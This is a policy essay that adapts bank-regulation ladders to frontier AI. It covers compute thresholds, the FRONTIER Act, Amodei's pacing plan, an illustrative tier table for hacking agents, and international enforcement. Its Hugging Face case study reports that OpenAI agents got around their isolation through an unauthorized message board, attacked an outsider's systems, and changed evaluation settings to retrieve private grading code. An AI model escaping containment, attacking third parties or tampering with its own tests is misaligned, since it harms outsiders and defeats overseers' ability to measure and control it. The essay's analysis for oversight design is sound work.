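Lowering the compute threshold is the quickest fix, but it may not last. Since June 2026, Anthropic has supported a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, a tenth of the current level. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the tenfold cut would offset only about two years of efficiency gains. A lower threshold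 would also cover more models that pose little danger.

A second measure would help more. A bank falls to a lower tier if it fails any one of several ratios, and an AI rule could similarly apply to any model that exceeded either a compute threshold or a capability score. A developer that trained a powerful model with little compute would still face the duties. The law could also state its purpose and let an agency adjust the numbers by public regulation, as section 38 does for most of the capital thresholds.

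But an agency could use that flexibility to relax its standards when they are most needed, as the Bank Board did. An AI law could let an agency tighten a threshold on its own but require a second body's approval to relax one. An overly strict threshold would then take longer to correct, so this rule suits thresholds that trigger testing better than those that stop development.

Some changes are neither stricter nor looser, such as replacing a test that has become too easy with a harder one. The regulator could then run both tests on the same models for a while and publish both results. When Japan tightened its definition of bad loans, figures under both definitions were available for the same banks on the same date, so anyone could see how much of the increase in reported bad loans came from the new definition.

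## What would an AI ladder require, and who would enforce it?

A measure has no effect until a law attaches duties to it and someone has to enforce them. A brief search of the web and research papers found no AI proposal modeled on section 38, though one may exist. Several proposals contain parts of section 38, and some borrow from other areas of bank regulation.

### Automatic triggers, buffers and supervisors

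*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, calls for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. A government that passed such a law would commit itself before it knew which company would reach a milestone first. But the paper is a short call to action and doesn't settle who would declare a milestone reached.

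Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from banking in much more detail, but from Basel III, the capital rules that banking authorities agreed internationally after the 2008 crisis. The proposal covers AI systems that developers use internally. It would require larger safety "buffers", such as tighter isolation, slower rollout and more audits, for riskier models. The main measure of risk multiplies three numbers:

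compute at risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* and *R*, which run from 0 to 1, compare its autonomy and reach with those of the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A model with *C* = 10²⁶, *A* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.2 scores 10²⁵. If the developer connects it to many more systems and *R* rises to 0.8, the score quadruples even though the model hasn't changed. The score should rise in this case because the harm a model can do depends on what it can reach.

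On the relative scale, though, a model's score can fall without the model becoming any less dangerous. If a rival builds an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, *A* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the first model's score halves. A bank's capital ratio, by contrast, doesn't improve when another bank takes more risks.

Mehta adds a score for how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, and a count of expert testing hours. An hour with full access to the model would count five times as much as an hour through the public interface. The regulator would have to respond publicly when a combined index showed capabilities surging, but could choose its response. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot. Mehta concedes that a critic could call the measures "estimates layered on estimates".

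In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for giving supervisors discretion instead of relying on fixed rules. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview employees, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. Wills thinks fixed rules would soon be out of date, but admits that supervisors may defer to companies that can pay them far more than the government does.

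The 2023 bank failures partly support this argument. Examiners noticed weaknesses that the capital ratios did not show, but they acted too late. An AI regulator would probably need both supervisors who can notice unexpected dangers and some minimum duties that apply once those dangers are noticed.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most relevant bill in Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act*, which members of both parties introduced on July 23, 2026. It has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier below.

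| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; get an annual outside audit; register; report quarterly on risks from internal use |
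| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports on its safety at least every six months |

A developer moves up the bill's tiers by earning and spending more, even if its models become no more dangerous, whereas a bank moves down section 38's tiers as its capital shrinks. The bill responds to danger itself mainly through an emergency power. If a verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary "may" then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A catastrophic risk is a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

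The bill's time limits make forbearance easy. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a fresh finding. These limits protect developers from orders that are no longer justified, but they also let a model back into use if the Secretary does nothing for 90 days after issuing a final order. A bank regulator, by contrast, breaks the law if it does nothing for 90 days about a critically undercapitalized bank.

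The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar problem in another proposed framework, which would require a government evaluation before each release. The evaluator couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little effect.

The FRONTIER Act also has a weak trigger. The agency could raise the compute threshold but never lower it, although better algorithms now let developers build powerful models with less compute. A developer that kept every model below 10²⁶ operations would have no duties under the Act. The verifier's standard is hard to check too. Under that standard, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that promised large enough benefits could argue for keeping a very dangerous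 model.

If the Secretary were reluctant to act, no other official could step in. The emergency power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Under section 38, by contrast, the OCC or the Federal Reserve needs the FDIC's written agreement to leave a failing bank open.

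LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listing showed the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, and there is no sign that the House has voted on it since. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but expected that regulation might take time.

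### Amodei's plan and the advantage of incumbents

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November. He proposes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace development generally, but he rejects a general pause. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

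The waiting period could bind a developer without an order, so it resembles section 38's automatic duties more than anything in the FRONTIER Act does. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should be mainly a floor that states are free to exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for a government power to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

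Critics object that such rules protect the companies that propose them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic, Amodei's company, is winning the race it wants to slow. Scientific American notes that Anthropic made an earlier call for a pause days after filing confidentially to go public (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation before.

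A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, so the rule's effects matter more than the company's motives. Compliance costs could keep out small rivals. If testing costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion, but a fifth of the budget of one that spends $100 million. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by exempting smaller companies from the most expensive duties. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only a handful of companies.

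Another version of the objection is that a speed limit may preserve the current ranking of developers, which exemptions for small companies don't address. If every developer has to wait 90 days between models, the leader stays in front. A ladder based on danger would protect the leader less, because the company with the most capable model would usually reach each threshold first, and its rivals could catch up while it ran tests. The ladder would lose this advantage if the law exempted models already in use.

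### An illustrative ladder

The table shows how section 38's structure might apply to one danger, AI agents that can break into computer networks. Nobody has proposed this ladder, and all its numbers are placeholders.

It uses two tests that the regulator would run itself. One counts how many stages of an attack on a simulated company network the model can complete. The other has an agent attempt 1,000 forbidden actions with the developer's safeguards running, and counts how many the safeguards fail to block.

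| Tier | Measured trigger | Developer's duty | Regulator's duty | Written reason for an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | Model completes half the stages of the attack | File a containment plan within 14 days and report monthly | Test the model's safeguards within 30 days | Test was faulty |
| 2. Restrict | More than 10 forbidden actions get through | Stop adding users, tools and computing power at once; file a repair plan within 14 days | Accept or reject the plan within 14 days | Growth would be safe; exception lapses after 30 days |
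| 3. Contain | More than 50 get through, an agent escapes its isolation, or the developer has no acceptable plan | Cut the model's outside connections at once; report within 24 hours | Send examiners within 72 hours; add at least one restriction within 7 days | Cutting connections would do more harm; a second agency agrees; exception lapses after 14 days |
| 4. Stop | Agents attack an outsider's systems, the developer can't account for every copy, or tier 3 lasts 60 days | Stop all use, secure the model and keep all records | Confirm the shutdown within 24 hours; maintain it until repairs pass the tests | Two agency heads certify that stopping is more dangerous; exception lapses after 7 days |

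Capability alone puts a model only in the first tier, where the duties are light enough that false alarms are tolerable. Placement in the higher tiers depends mostly on the model's safeguards, as a bank's tier depends on its capital. A developer with a very capable model could stay in tier 1 indefinitely by keeping leaks through its safeguards below the limit.

As in section 38, the developer's most urgent duties start without an order, and a regulator that wants to wait must keep justifying the delay. A developer that fails to produce an acceptable plan also falls under Tier 3, just as an undercapitalized bank that fails to produce one faces the fourth tier's rules.

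Luck would affect which tier a model landed in. If 0.8 percent of forbidden actions get through in the long run, a regulator should expect 8 in 1,000 attempts. But if the attempts are independent, there is about an 18 percent chance that the count will exceed a limit of 10, which would put a model that belongs in tier 1 into tier 2. With 10,000 attempts and a limit of 100, that chance falls to about 1 percent. Automated tests make the extra attempts practical, so a regulator has little reason to use small samples.

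The ladder covers only hacking. Help with biological weapons would need different tests and probably a final tier that begins before any real incident.

### Testing the ladder on the Hugging Face break-in

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that August. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from one another. They communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored.

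The illustrative ladder would have applied in stages:

- **Before the evaluation.** Models that could do this would probably have been in tier 1 already, so OpenAI would have filed a containment plan and the regulator would have tested the safeguards.
- **When agents got around their isolation to use the message board.** This would have triggered tier 3. OpenAI would have had to cut the agents' outside connections at once and report within 24 hours, but only if it had noticed.
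- **When the agents attacked Hugging Face.** This would have triggered tier 4, and a report from Hugging Face would have been enough to start the regulator's 24 hours.

A ladder should accept reports from victims, employees and outside researchers as well as developers. Hugging Face publicly described the break-in five days before OpenAI did. If deadlines ran only from the developer's report, the regulator would have depended on the company with the most to lose from reporting.

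Even a 24-hour deadline could have limited only what happened after the break-in. Depositors took less than two days to bring down Silicon Valley Bank, and a large group of agents can act faster than depositors. The best chance to prevent the attack was in tier 1. Requiring isolation there would not have been enough, because OpenAI already thought its agents were isolated. Someone also needed to try to break the isolation before the evaluation began.

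Agents also interfered with the measurement. In an account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI says that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Bank managers sometimes changed the assumptions in their stress tests, but with AI the system being tested can also change the test. The regulator would have to run its tests on machines that the agents being tested couldn't reach.

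The FRONTIER Act would probably have achieved less in this case. It counts loss of control over a frontier model as a serious incident, so OpenAI might have had to report the escape within 72 hours of learning of it. But if the models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has suggested, the company would not have had to report it. An emergency order would have required the Secretary to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, which would have been hard to show from this break-in alone.

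### A dangerous model has no receiver

Section 38 ends in receivership, which works because a failed bank's assets are still useful to somebody else. The FDIC can sell a bad loan at a discount, and the loan does no further harm. But a model that attacks other companies' computers would still do so after a receiver sold it.

The last tier of an AI ladder therefore has to be shutdown, which leaves the model's customers without a replacement. Mehta suggests developers prepare emergency shutdown plans, like the "living wills" in which large banks explain how they could be wound up. A developer could also keep an older, safer model ready to take over the work. Like an FDIC bridge bank, it would make a shutdown less disruptive and so easier to order.

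Shutdown works only while the developer controls every copy of the model, and a thief can copy the weights, the file of numbers that training produces. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps them evade an order. The orders would also cover modified versions of the model, but they would not reach a copy on an unknown server abroad. If a developer has published the weights, there may be thousands of copies, so the final decision on such a model has to come before release.

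AI also has no counterpart to the FDIC, whose insurance fund pays when regulators close a bank too late. When an AI system causes harm, the victims bear any loss the developer can't pay or isn't required to pay, and no agency loses money. Mehta adds that no central bank can supply emergency help if a harmful system spreads.

Lawsuits would make developers pay for some of the harm, but only up to what they own. Suppose a company worth $200 billion can release a model with a 95 percent chance of earning $20 billion and a 5 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. On average, the release costs society $31 billion more than it earns. But the owners can lose at most $200 billion, so they expect to gain $9 billion. A nearly insolvent bank has the same incentive to gamble. A fund financed by developers could compensate some victims and, perhaps more usefully, give one agency a financial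 reason to oppose delays in enforcement.

A regulator may also hesitate to stop one of the few leading developers, as governments hesitated to let the largest banks fail in 2008. If hospitals, software companies and government departments all use the same model, shutting it down could do serious damage within hours. The regulator's threat to act is more believable if it can stop one model, or one use of a model, without closing the company. The FRONTIER Act allows such partial orders.

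### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which could give a regulator much better information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

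OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators have much of the access that bank examiners have, but none of the authority. A bank can't choose its examiners, and the examiners' agency can issue binding orders. METR can publish a finding, but the developer decides what to do about it. Publication may be enough when customers or investors care about the danger, but it is less reliable when most of the potential victims are outsiders.

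Because METR has a position inside both companies, it may be the first to know if the same trick defeats the safeguards at both. Mehta would have a government office look for such patterns, because no single developer can see them. METR could look for them only if its confidentiality agreements let it compare what it learns at each company.

A law could use this access to trigger action by the regulator without giving the evaluators power to shut anything down. If an evaluator found that an agent had escaped its isolation, that finding would start the regulator's deadline. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would play a similar role, but in a referral they would only ask the Secretary to consider acting. The developer would also choose and pay its verifier, so it could look for a lenient one.

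### When a government spares its own developer

Several governments might agree on a ladder but disagree about who must act on it. A country that is lenient with its banks usually pays for much of the damage itself, as the United States did with its thrifts. A country that is lenient with its AI developers could keep the profits while more of the harm falls on other countries.

Suppose a dangerous AI model brings its developer's home country $10 billion in benefits and causes an expected $30 billion in harm worldwide, $6 billion of it at home. The home country gains $4 billion if its government lets the model run, even though the world loses $20 billion. Sharing better information won't change the government's decision, because it may already know these figures.

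Other governments could change the calculation through their own markets. If they restricted the developer's sales and cost the home country more than $4 billion, stopping the model would become the cheaper choice. An agreement could therefore assign three tasks:

1. Any participating country's testing institute could declare that a model had reached a tier, using published tests, and another country's institute would have to confirm the result.
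2. The developer's home government would have to act by the deadline or publish its reasons for waiting.
3. If it did neither, the other governments would have to restrict the model, and perhaps the developer's access to chips and data centers, in their own territory.

Each government would enforce this using its domestic powers, so no international body would be needed. But each would also be tempted to wait for the others to act first, because its own companies might depend on the model. Foreign institutes also couldn't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, which is a large gap because the most capable models are often unreleased.

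The European Union already has some of the powers the third task requires. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), The Next Web reports that since August 2 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The leading American developers sell in Europe, so these powers affect them even without US action.

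The Commission can choose whether to use these powers, and it has moved slowly by the standards of section 38. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) says the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. A December opening would come about five months after the Hugging Face break-in and four months after the Commission gained its powers.

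Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts developers' internal tests outside the law. Mehta notes that tools a developer never intends to sell remain largely outside any formal regime. Banning sales would do little about a model that its developer uses only internally.

China would be harder to reach, because its developers depend less on Western customers. Amodei welcomes a new hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. The two governments could also use it to declare that a model had reached a tier, but neither has agreed to act on such a declaration. They could start by agreeing to answer each one in writing within a few days. This wouldn't force either government to stop a model, but one that wanted to protect its own developer would have to say so.
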